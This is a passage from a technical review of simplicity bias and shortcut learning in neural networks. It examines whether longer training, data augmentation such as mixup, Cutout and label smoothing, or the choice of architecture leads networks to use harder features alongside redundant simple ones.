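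## Does longer training bring in the harder feature?

Longer training could give a network time to learn a harder feature, or it could just make the network more confident in the simple one. Both possibilities have support in the literature, and they lead to different predictions about fully redundant data.

### Simple functions first

Evidence that networks learn in order of difficulty suggests that longer training could bring in the harder feature. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) conjectured that a network passes through a series of increasingly complex functions during training. Under this conjecture, up to a certain time, the first function could predict everything the network can predict about the label. After that, the network keeps what it shares with the first function and adds more. The paper supported this with experiments on CIFAR images,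 using shallower convolutional networks as the simpler functions. The large network retained the simple functions even when it began to overfit.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, summarizes later evidence for the same order. Networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between inputs, and only later more complicated statistics.

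This evidence comes mostly from data where simple functions make many mistakes. The loss then stays well above zero, and the network can lower it by learning a harder function. On fully redundant data, the simple feature makes no mistakes, so we can't tell from the order of learning alone whether the network ever learns the harder feature.

### How one feature starves another

Longer training may not bring in the harder feature because of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to strong and weak features in networks trained with cross-entropy.

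The effect comes from the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ in the gradient of the logistic loss, where $m=y f(x)$ is the example's margin. This gradient weight, which the analysis of SAM treated as the example's influence, scales the example's contribution to learning every feature. If the simple feature has already raised the margin to 5, the example's contribution to learning the harder feature shrinks to about a 75th of its size at a margin of zero.

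If the margin is the same on every example and grows at a rate equal to the gradient weight, it reaches $m$ at training time $t=m+e^m-1$.

| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 103 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9,905 |

The gradient weight never reaches zero, so the network never stops learning. But an example's total gradient weight up to time $t$ equals its margin, which grows only with the logarithm of time. Reaching a margin of 9.2 takes about 96 times as long as reaching 4.6, and only doubles the total.

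Fully redundant data are the worst case because the gradients shrink for every example at once. The data contain no conflicting examples, whose gradients would stay large, and no examples that lack the simple feature, whose gradient weight would stay near 0.5.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for the XOR task, the shortcut at first outgrows the harder feature even when the share of conflicting examples is constant. The proof requires that share to shrink towards zero only for the later, lasting suppression of the harder feature.

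Even a very long run may do little for a feature that depends on the same fading gradients. Let $p$ and $q$ be one hidden unit's responses to the simple and the harder feature, and let the margin be $p^2+q^2$ on every example. If $g$ is the gradient weight, the responses grow as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2gp,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2rgq$$

where $r<1$ measures how much weaker the harder feature's gradient is. Dividing the second equation by the first removes both $g$ and time, leaving

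$$\frac{q}{q_0}=\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{r}$$

Suppose both responses start at 0.01 and $r=0.1$. When the margin reaches 4.6, $p$ is about 2.1 and $q$ is 0.017. When the margin doubles to 9.2, $q$ rises only to 0.018. In this model, longer training strengthens the harder feature only as far as it also strengthens the simple one. Real networks have many units, and some may start out better aligned with the harder feature, so the model illustrates the mechanism but does not predict what a particular network will do.

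*Gradient Starvation* proves a related result: with weight decay, making one feature stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to the other. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing forever, so training has a definite end point.

A two-weight example shows the size of the effect. Let the margin be $s_1\theta_1+s_2\theta_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the features' strengths and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights. With a weight-decay strength of 0.1 and both features at strength 1, each contributes about 1.06 to the final margin. If the first feature's strength rises to 3, the second contributes only 0.34, even though its own strength is still 1. Training longer would not raise that contribution, because training has already converged. The second feature still contributes something, so starvation in this sense is milder than extreme simplicity bias. The theorem also covers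 only two weakly coupled features, in a network whose weights barely move from their starting values.

The paper's main illustration is closer to extreme simplicity bias. A network with 500 hidden units classifies points from two interlocking crescents, one per class. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift allowed a straight boundary to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not produce a curved boundary, and neither did Adam, dropout, weight decay or batch normalization.

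This is the most direct published test of training length on nearly redundant features, but it is small. The paper trains for 10,000 full-batch steps by default and does not state in its text how long the longer runs were. Their length matters because, in the simple model above, ten times as many steps would add only about 2.3 to the margin.

The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the outputs. This penalises the network for becoming more confident in a feature it already uses. On the crescents, it produced a curved boundary. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. On a version of Coloured MNIST where colour usually indicates the label in training but the colours are mostly reversed in the test set, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%.

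In the Coloured MNIST experiment, the penalty began at step 450, about when ordinary overfitting started. These results suggest that growing confidence is a bigger obstacle to learning the harder feature than lack of time. However, both image datasets contain conflicting examples, and the Coloured MNIST tuning used the test environment.

### When the 2020 runs stopped

Shah and colleagues stopped their runs on redundant data after 500 epochs, or earlier if the training loss fell below 0.01. If every example had the same margin, a loss of 0.01 would correspond to a margin of 4.6. The networks would have gone through the fast part of training but little of the slow part.

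On the synthetic data, the margins were probably very uneven. The linear feature ranges from 0.1 to 1 in size, so if a network's score is proportional to it, the largest margins are ten times the smallest. At an average loss of 0.01, the margin is then about 1.8 for the examples nearest the boundary and about 18 for those furthest away. The nearest examples still have a gradient weight of 0.14, more than a quarter of its starting value, and their margins are the ones a slab feature could improve most. The stopping rule may therefore have ended these runs while some useful gradient remained.

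On MNIST-CIFAR, the decaying learning rate limited training more than the number of epochs did. Shah and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.05 and multiplied it by 0.2 every 30 epochs, so after 150 epochs it was 0.000016. The learning rates over all 500 epochs add up to the same total as about 38 epochs at the starting rate, and the first 30 epochs account for 80% of it. Removing the epoch limit would have changed almost nothing, so a real test of longer training would also need a learning rate that stays high.

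Some evidence suggests that stopping training early did not determine the result. Training for 10 million updates with strong weight decay on the noisy-linear data made no real difference, and neither did Barsbey and colleagues' much lower stopping loss. However, neither test used fully redundant data.

Training somewhat longer probably would not have reversed Shah and colleagues' findings. Their runs do not show whether the scores would begin to depend slightly on the harder features after very long training.

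### Margin maximization

Theory only partly supports the hope that, given unlimited training time, a network would use every feature to move its decision boundary as far as possible from the data.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, restate a theorem about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Larger weights alone can then raise every margin, so a fair comparison has to correct for their size. The normalized margin does this:

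$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\, y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^{L}}$$

Once the average logistic loss falls below $(\ln 2)/n$ for $n$ training examples, gradient flow brings the loss to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges. With 50,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.000014. Shah and colleagues' stopping loss of 0.01 is roughly 700 times as high, so their runs could end long before this result applies.

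The final direction is a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i$$

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a best solution, but a better solution may exist elsewhere. Suppose the margin is $p^2+4q^2$ on every example, where $p$ and $q$ are now two weights, one for each feature. Using only the first feature, with $p=1$ and $q=0$, is a stationary point. Using only the second, with $p=0$ and $q=\tfrac12$, is also a stationary point, with a normalized margin four times as large. Gradient flow would leave the worse point in this example if $q$ started even slightly away from zero, but it is not guaranteed to leave such points in larger networks.

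Lyu and colleagues show that even endless training can leave a network with a straight boundary when a curved one would have a larger normalized margin. They add just three examples, all with the same label, to data that a straight boundary can separate. One lies far from the best straight boundary, and the other two lie very close to it but far from each other. A network with one hidden layer, trained from small starting weights, then converges to a straight boundary.

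This happens because of the first moments of training, when the outputs are close to zero and all examples have nearly the same weight in the gradient. With the three added examples, the distant one dominates the average gradient and turns the hidden units towards a common direction. By the time the network has fitted the data, its units no longer point in enough different directions to bend the decision boundary.

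Lyu and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for symmetric data, in which every input $x$ has a partner $-x$ with the opposite label. With small enough starting weights, the network usually converges to the straight boundary with the largest margin, and no curved boundary has a larger one. They describe this as a form of extreme simplicity bias that lasts to the end of training.

But this result can't apply to Shah and colleagues' data with linear and slab features. Reversing the sign of an input reverses the class that the linear feature indicates but not the class that a slab indicates. The two features would then indicate different classes for the reversed input, which never happens in fully redundant data.

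Even a network with the largest possible normalized margin might not use every feature. The normalized margin measures confidence relative to the size of the weights, not distance in input space. Morwani and colleagues proved that relying on the linear feature alone can give the most confidence for a given weight size.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that early alignment can also last when the loss stays above zero. They studied regression with squared loss, where the target is a linear function of the input plus random noise. With small starting weights, units that are active on the same examples receive similar gradients, so they gather into a few groups. With at least on the order of $d^3\log d$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension, the trained network behaves like two units and is nearly linear. It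 never fits the noise, even with enough units to do so.

This result counts against the idea that a network will eventually learn anything that lowers its training loss. However, the only thing left to learn in the task is noise, and ignoring noise is useful, so the result does not show that a network would ignore a harder feature that reliably predicts the label.

### When more time favours the shortcut

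Longer training can also make a network's output rely more on a shortcut. In Dragutinović and colleagues' digit-and-pixel experiment, accuracy on digits without the pixel peaked and then fell, even though the networks still encoded both features.

Izmailov and colleagues also found a difference between the features networks encode and those their outputs use, on several benchmarks with conflicting examples. They tested group DRO and methods that reweight the data towards rare groups. On some datasets, worst-group accuracy fell considerably as training continued, so early stopping was crucial for networks that kept their original last layer. But with a new last layer, networks trained with and without early stopping performed about equally well. Early stopping therefore seems to affect how well the last layer uses the features more than it affects the features themselves.

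Memorization is a plausible reason for the decline, because once a network has memorized the rare examples, using the shortcut no longer raises its training loss. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this explanation or show whether the same decline occurs with plain training. Choosing when to stop also requires validation data in which the shortcut sometimes fails.

Grokking, in which test accuracy rises suddenly long after training accuracy is nearly perfect, shows that late training can also improve the rule a network has learned. But late training doesn't clearly favour harder features. Yunis connects grokking with a fall in the rank of the weights, which suggests that the late solution is often simpler than the memorized one it replaces.

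### Recent experiments with longer runs

*Sometimes less is more* compares training lengths, though only for a feature with no simpler feature competing against it. A small Transformer was trained to predict whether a hidden set of nine bits, among 18 input bits, contained an odd number of ones. The runs used the same architecture and dataset size but different numbers of training steps.

| Training examples | Maximum steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
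|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 10,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 24,000 | 30,000 | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples, training for ten times as many steps took the network from chance accuracy to learning the rule perfectly. But this network had no easier way to reduce its loss, so its examples kept large gradient weights until it learned the rule.

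In another experiment in the same paper, five simple features each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one harder feature always predicted it. Transformers and fully connected networks trained for up to 100,000 steps. On a dataset of 8,000 examples, both fitted about 99.9% of the training data but mostly failed to use the perfect feature when it involved ten or more bits. When each step used a fresh batch of examples, the fully connected networks consistently did better, while the Transformers often did worse. Long training on a small dataset thus allowed the networks to memorize the examples instead of learning the harder feature.

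More data can also help without more training steps. One task had a simple feature that predicted the label correctly 85% of the time and another feature whose difficulty and reliability varied. Fully connected networks limited to 10,000 steps learned to use the best available feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. This agrees with Marty and colleagues' theory, in which the number of examples determines when a network switches to a more complex feature. The Transformers in the same task received more steps along with more data, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

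We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the effect of training length when the data has several perfect features. The runs in *Sometimes less is more* normally stop at 99.99% training accuracy, which is when the slow growth of the margins would become interesting. A clean test would keep the learning rate constant, continue well past that point, and scramble each feature after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million steps. Equal intervals would be less informative because the margins grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

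## Does data augmentation change the bias or only the data?

Shah and colleagues did not use data augmentation in their standard runs. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, usually in a new way each epoch.

Augmentation can weaken reliance on a simple feature by making that feature unreliable, as random recolouring does when colour is the shortcut, or by changing how easy each feature is to learn. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them. Blurring removes much of the grass's fine texture but leaves the cow's outline. If most cows in the data face right, random flips also help the network learn the rarer left-facing ones.

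The digit-and-photograph images show how much the methods differ. In this example, the first image is a zero above a car, and methods that need a second image use a one above a truck.

| Change to the first image | Digit | Photograph | Label | Does the digit give the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | zero | car | car | yes |
| Mask the top half, or crop it away | none | car | car | no |
| Paste in the other digit, keep the label | one | car | car | no, it misleads |
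| Paste in the other digit, split the label | one | car | half car, half truck | no |
| Blend the images 70:30 | 70% zero, 30% one | 70% car, 30% truck | 70% car, 30% truck | yes |

A network that ignores the photograph gives every masked image the same score, so its average loss on those images can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Pasting in the wrong digit while keeping the label creates conflicting examples.

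Splitting the label instead favours using both features equally, not just the photograph. Let $d$ be +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and let $c$ be +1 for a truck and −1 for a car. A network with score $5d$ has a loss of about 2.5 on the half-and-half image, while one with score $5(d+c)$ gives it a score of zero and gets the lowest possible loss, 0.69. The second network also does well on the original images.

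Blending leaves the data fully redundant, because the mixture of digits still gives the mixture of labels.

### Colour, blur and noise

These methods mainly weaken features that depend on exact colours or fine texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured their effect on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

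| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + augmenting more of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
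| + three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so augmentation did more than reduce texture answers. But texture may not be the simpler feature. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on large letters made up of small letters, and the networks learned to name the large letter (the shape) at least as accurately as the small one (the texture). The augmentation experiment therefore shows that augmentation can change which feature networks rely on, but not that it can overcome a preference for simplicity.

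These methods could also strengthen the bias if the harder feature is the more detailed one. On MNIST-CIFAR, a strong blur would leave zeros and ones easy to tell apart but make cars and trucks much harder to tell apart, so a network would probably rely even more on the digit.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticize the conflict test because its textures also carry colour and parts of outlines, and cover the background as well as the object. Their test suppresses one feature at a time and measures how much of its original accuracy a network keeps. They shuffle a coarse grid of patches to disrupt global shape and a finer grid to disrupt local shape.

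| Feature suppressed | ResNet-50, basic augmentation | ResNet-50, modern training recipe | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 83.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Local shape | 27.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% |
| Texture | 79.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

The network with the modern recipe lost less accuracy in every test, which suggests that it depended less on any one feature. The recipe also includes stronger regularization and longer training, so augmentation may account for only part of the difference. Burgert and colleagues note that Cutout, which blanks out part of an image during training, resembles their patch shuffling. Training on damaged images could therefore explain some of the gain.

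In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that suppression tests have another problem, because the loss in accuracy depends on how much useful information the test removes as well as on what the network relies on. When they compared blur and grid distortion over the range where both did similar damage, networks relied more on texture than on shape. This problem casts doubt on rankings of features within one network, but it matters less for comparing two networks on the same test, which is the comparison relevant to augmentation.

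### Cropping and shifting

Random cropping can strengthen reliance on local features. The standard ImageNet method takes a crop covering from 8% to 100% of the image, so it often cuts off an object's outline but leaves plenty of texture. When Hermann and colleagues replaced random crops with centre crops, shape bias rose by 4.6 to 9.3 points across the four architectures they tested, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 3 to 9.3 points.

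Small shifts can weaken a shortcut even when it still predicts the class. Shen and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a row of random pixels to some of the training images. In one version, the row was at height 9 in cat images and 22 in dog images, counting from the top. They then moved only the row, by up to two pixels in either direction each epoch. The row's position still gave the class whenever the row was present, yet accuracy on test images without the row improved. Ordinary random crops often helped more, probably because they also shifted useful features.

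This is some of the best evidence that augmentation can do more than remove a shortcut. But some training images had no row, so the data was not fully redundant. Small shifts would probably have little effect on MNIST-CIFAR, since a convolutional network can easily recognize a digit that has moved two pixels.

### Cutout and CutMix

Cutout blanks out a random region of an image, while CutMix fills it with the same region of another image and mixes the two images' labels in proportion to area. Both weaken the features in that region. They could strengthen simplicity bias if the shortcut fills the whole image, as a background colour does, and the harder feature is a small object that a single cut can remove.

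Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, prove that these methods help networks learn rare features. Each example in their data is a set of $P$ patches, where $P$ is at least 8, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers:

- One patch contains a feature that identifies the label $y=\pm1$. Each class has several such features, and the $k$-th appears with probability $\rho_k$. Features can be common, rare or extremely rare.
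- One patch contains strong random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_d$, plus a faint trace of a common feature from a randomly chosen class.
- The other patches contain weaker noise with standard deviation $\sigma_b$.

The network has one set of weights per class and adds up its responses to all the patches:

$$f(X)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big[\phi\big(w_1\cdot x^{(p)}\big)-\phi\big(w_{-1}\cdot x^{(p)}\big)\Big]$$

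Here $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative values. Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss over all $n$ examples. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes

$$n\ \gg\ \sigma_d^2 d\ \gg\ \rho_{\text{rare}}\,n\ \gg\ \sigma_b^2 d\ \gg\ \rho_{\text{extremely rare}}\,n$$

With high probability, and up to errors that vanish as $d$ grows, the test accuracies are then

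$$\text{plain: } 1-\tfrac12\!\!\sum_{\substack{\text{rare and}\\ \text{extremely rare}}}\!\!\rho_k,\qquad \text{Cutout: } 1-\tfrac12\!\!\sum_{\text{extremely rare}}\!\!\rho_k,\qquad \text{CutMix: } 1$$

If common features appear in 80% of examples, rare ones in 16% and extremely rare ones in 4%, these accuracies are 90%, 98% and 100%. All three methods classify every original training example correctly. The results for plain training and Cutout hold for any training time up to a large polynomial in $d$, so training somewhat longer would not change them.

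With plain training, the network misses the rare features because it memorizes noise first. Early in training, the response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of examples that contain it. The response to a noise patch, which appears in only one example, grows in proportion to the patch's squared length, about $\sigma_d^2d$ or $\sigma_b^2d$. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half in each class, with one feature of each type per class and squared noise lengths of 150 and 40.

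| What the network can learn | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Common feature | 400 |
| Strong noise in one example | 150 |
| Rare feature | 80 |
| Weak noise in one example | 40 |
| Extremely rare feature | 20 |

The network learns the common feature, then fits the remaining examples by memorizing their strong noise. The gradients from those examples shrink before the network can learn the rare feature. The memorized noise is useless on a new example with a rare feature, so the prediction depends on the faint trace of a common feature and is right half the time.

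Cutout produces some copies without the strong noise patch, and from those the network learns the rare feature faster than it memorizes the remaining noise. It still can't learn the extremely rare feature, because there are too many weak noise patches to cut out. With CutMix, the loss is lowest when every patch of an example contributes equally to the output, as with the score $5(d+c)$ above. The network therefore has to learn every feature, but it also memorizes noise from every patch, which Oh and Yun acknowledge could hurt in practice.

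The theorem concerns rare features rather than complex ones, and each example in its data model contains only one full-strength feature. It applies to fully redundant data only by analogy, with the digit corresponding to the strong noise. Cutout's measured effect on feature reliance is also small, with shape bias rising from 19.5% to 21.4% in Hermann and colleagues' tests.

### Swaps aimed at a known shortcut

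Someone who knows where the shortcut is can remove it more directly. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) label patches in a few hundred images and use them to train a second network, which lets them swap backgrounds automatically throughout the training set. They report that the method is very effective even when no training image breaks the link between background and label. This is one of the few recent results on data with no conflicting examples, though the labelled patches supply information that ordinary training lacks.

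Generating the missing combinations can be harder. *HSFM* (2026) describes trying this with a diffusion model on images that combine digits and photographs, about 10% of which were conflicting examples. The diffusion model had trouble adding the rare combinations because the images are so small and artificial.

### Mixup

Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportions. It can help a network learn a rare or neglected feature, but it can also make the network rely entirely on a shortcut.

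*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studies data much like Oh and Yun's, with one common and one rare feature per class. Plain training again memorizes noise and gets about half of the rare-feature examples wrong, while mixup brings the test error close to zero. The network squares each unit's response, so the gradient is proportional to that response. Suppose a unit responds to the common feature $v$ with strength 1 and to the rare feature $v'$ with strength 0. An unmixed example containing $v'$ gives the unit no push towards $v'$. A blended patch $0.7v+0.3v'$ produces a response of 0.7 and therefore a push of $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$ towards $v'$. With mixup, learning the common feature therefore starts the network learning the rare one.

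That mechanism needs both features in the same patch. In MNIST-CIFAR, blending combines digits with digits and photographs with photographs, so it probably wouldn't help there.

*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies data that is closer to fully redundant. Each class has two features, both present in every example, and either is enough to identify the class. Networks trained without mixup learn exactly one of the two features for nearly every class, while networks trained with mixup on equal blends learn both. A feature counts as learned if the network still answers correctly when the other feature is set to zero.

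They tested the idea by attaching a second image to each training image, always from the same other class. They scaled the original by a random number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and the attached image by $1-\gamma$, then blanked out the attached image at test time.

| Test error | Plain training | Mixup, equal blends | Mixup, random blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.55% | 14.84% | 9.66% |
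| CIFAR-10 | 27.77% | 22.29% | 18.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.28% | 53.61% | 53.42% |

Mixup clearly reduced reliance on the attached images. But plain training did not produce extreme simplicity bias, which would have given an error near 90% on the ten-class datasets. Neither image was simpler than the other, and when $\gamma$ was close to 1 the attached image almost disappeared, so it wasn't always available as a shortcut.

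Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, reach the opposite result when one feature varies less than the other. They prove that linear classifiers trained with mixup or label smoothing rely almost entirely on the feature that varies least within each class. Label smoothing doesn't change the images, but it replaces a label such as "100% truck" with "95% truck, 5% car".

With that label, the loss is lowest at a score of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94, and a higher score increases it. If a feature has the same strength in every truck image, a classifier can give them all this score, for a loss of 0.20. If its strength is 0.5 in half of the images and 1.5 in the other half, the lowest possible loss is about 0.26. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such penalty.

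This also explains the favourable result. In a simplified version of Chidambaram and colleagues' data, the two features have strengths $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. Each varies, but their sum is always 1, so a network that uses both equally gets a constant score. Mixup favours whichever feature or combination of features makes the output most constant.

Chidambaram and Ge's digit experiment is the most direct test of mixup on redundant features. They gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own dim background colour, so both colour and shape indicated the label, and reassigned the colours at test time. A network with one hidden layer had high test error at every strength of mixup and label smoothing they tried. Plain training with weight decay gave a much lower error at every amount of decay they tested. The colours had to be dim for weight decay to work, because it favours whichever feature separates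 the classes more widely.

Mixup can therefore strengthen the bias on redundant data. It may well do so on MNIST-CIFAR, where handwritten zeros and ones vary much less than photographs of cars and trucks.

### Whether changing the data counts

One objection is that augmentation changes only the data and leaves the network's preference for simple features intact. After masking, the digit is no longer enough to fit the training data, so a network that always uses the simplest sufficient feature has to use the photograph. In Marty and colleagues' theory, too, the preference for short descriptions is fixed and the data determine which feature the network uses. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly classes masking, mixup, CutMix and shortcut swapping as data-centric techniques, separate from changes to the model.

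The objection seems right for masking and swapping. These methods work by breaking the redundancy, so their success is not evidence of what gradient descent does when the redundancy remains.

The argument that augmentation changes only the data is less convincing for shifts. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the row of pixels still gave the class wherever it appeared. A row at any of five heights may be a more complex feature than a row at one height, in which case the network's bias toward simplicity hasn't changed. But then augmentation can change which feature is simplest while both remain reliable, which is more than taking away a feature the network could have used.

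Label smoothing is a stronger counterexample, although it isn't augmentation in the usual sense. It leaves the images and their features unchanged, but the network relies on a different feature because the training objective has changed. Mixup changes both the images and the objective.

Zou and colleagues found that most of mixup's benefit comes early, and that switching it off partway through training gives equal or lower test error. The network then trains on the original data but keeps the rare feature it has learned. If augmentation worked only by removing the choice between features, restoring that choice should undo its effect. However, their rare feature was not redundant, as the CIFAR image is in MNIST-CIFAR, so a network trained on that dataset might still drift back towards the digit.

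A cleaner way to change the preference is to keep the data and the objective fixed. Using collages of a digit and a photograph, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted the network's reliance between the two by changing only its activation function.

Augmentation is a normal part of training, so any prediction of what an ordinary image classifier will rely on has to account for it. But the original claim was about networks trained on data in which every feature perfectly predicts the label. Only methods that keep the features perfect, such as small shifts, mixup and label smoothing, can test that claim. The clearest result among them is that mixup and label smoothing can make the bias worse.

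## Do architecture and starting weights change which feature wins?

Changing the architecture could weaken extreme simplicity bias by leading a network to use several redundant features instead of one. It could also leave the network relying on a single feature, but a different one that the new architecture makes easier to learn. Shah and colleagues found neither effect in the fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks they trained, which all relied on the same simple feature. They did not test transformers or activation functions designed for a particular task.

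### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Each synthetic example contains two hidden numbers, one for a core feature and one for a shortcut, and the sign of each predicts the label with a chosen accuracy. The researchers multiply each number by a chosen size, spread it over 100 input values along a random direction, and add the two results. A larger size makes a feature more available but no more predictive.

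The reliance score runs from −1, for a network that follows only the core feature, to +1, for one that follows only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the best classifier for the same data. The core feature was always 90% accurate, and the training set had 3,200 examples.

Eight-layer ReLU networks preferred the more available feature when both features were equally accurate. When the shortcut was large enough, they preferred it even if it was less accurate, with a bias of 0.53 in one illustrated case. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce this bias.

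A similar effect appeared in images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle's colour was the less accurate predictor.

A straight boundary is enough to classify by either synthetic feature, so the complexity of the boundary can't explain why the networks rely more on one. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues passed one feature through extra random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to recover, and the networks relied more on the other. This result is closer to simplicity bias in the usual sense.

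The result for linear networks may depend on having training examples where the features disagree. With such examples, squared loss has a single best linear fit, and rescaling a feature doesn't change that fit's predictions. If the features always agree, many combinations of them fit the data perfectly. In that case, if one feature is twice as large as another, gradient descent starting from zero weights gives it four times as much influence on the output.

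Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks are unbiased, but this follows almost directly from how they measure bias. They rescale a feature and check whether the learned function changes, apart from its overall size. In their setting a linear network can learn only one function, so the answer is always no. Yet that function is proportional to

$$a_1^2\mu_1 z_1+a_2^2\mu_2 z_2$$

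where $a_i$ is a feature's size, $\mu_i$ increases with its accuracy, and $z_i$ is its hidden number. The larger of two equally accurate features therefore still has more influence.

For ReLU networks, their theorem predicts that the network will be more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a_i\mu_i$. A shortcut that is 85% accurate would need to be about 1.24 times as large as a core feature that is 90% accurate to win, and a shortcut that is 60% accurate would need to be about 5 times as large. These figures are only a rough guide because the proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes very tightly clustered data.

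Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a less favourable conclusion about linear networks. They divide the data into groups, such as dark cats and light cats. Suppose the groups' average inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and every group has the same spread $\sigma$. After training on squared loss, the direction of a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of size

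$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

When two ordinary groups each make up 47.5% of the data and two conflicting groups each make up 2.5%, the ordinary groups' directions get about 3.9 times the weight of the conflicting groups' directions at $\sigma=0.3$, but only 1.1 times at $\sigma=0.05$.

The two papers disagree partly because they use different standards. Lim and colleagues measure how much the shortcut influences the output, while Hermann and colleagues subtract the influence it would have in the best classifier for the training distribution. A linear network can be unbiased by the second standard and still fail when the shortcut stops predicting the label.

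### What each architecture finds simple

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) define a function as simple if the architecture can express it with few units, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. The units are hidden neurons in a fully connected network, filters in a convolutional network and attention heads in a transformer. For a ReLU network, fewer units means fewer kinks in the function. This is close to Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts the linear pieces of the boundary.

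The theory explains why networks often use only a few units early in training. The saddle points of deep linear networks, where learning pauses between patterns, also exist in these other architectures. At each saddle point, a large network computes a function that a smaller network could compute. From suitable starting weights, training approaches such a point, stays near it for a while, and then brings one or a few more units into use.

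Zhang and colleagues study the order in which a network learns features, rather than whether it still ignores some after training. But their account suggests why redundancy matters. If the units already in use can bring the loss to zero, using more can't lower it further, so a harder feature that needs extra units would stay unused.

Because the units differ, the same feature can be hard for one architecture and easy for another. *Sometimes less is more* cites a 2025 proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar about parity tasks, in which the label depends on a hidden set of bits. The proof shows that a single attention head can find those bits efficiently, while a comparable fully connected network cannot.

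In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers on images with planted shortcuts whose position and brightness correlated with the class. Vision transformers, especially those without positional encodings, made almost no use of the real image features. Convolutional networks trained at lower learning rates were less prone to relying on the shortcut completely.

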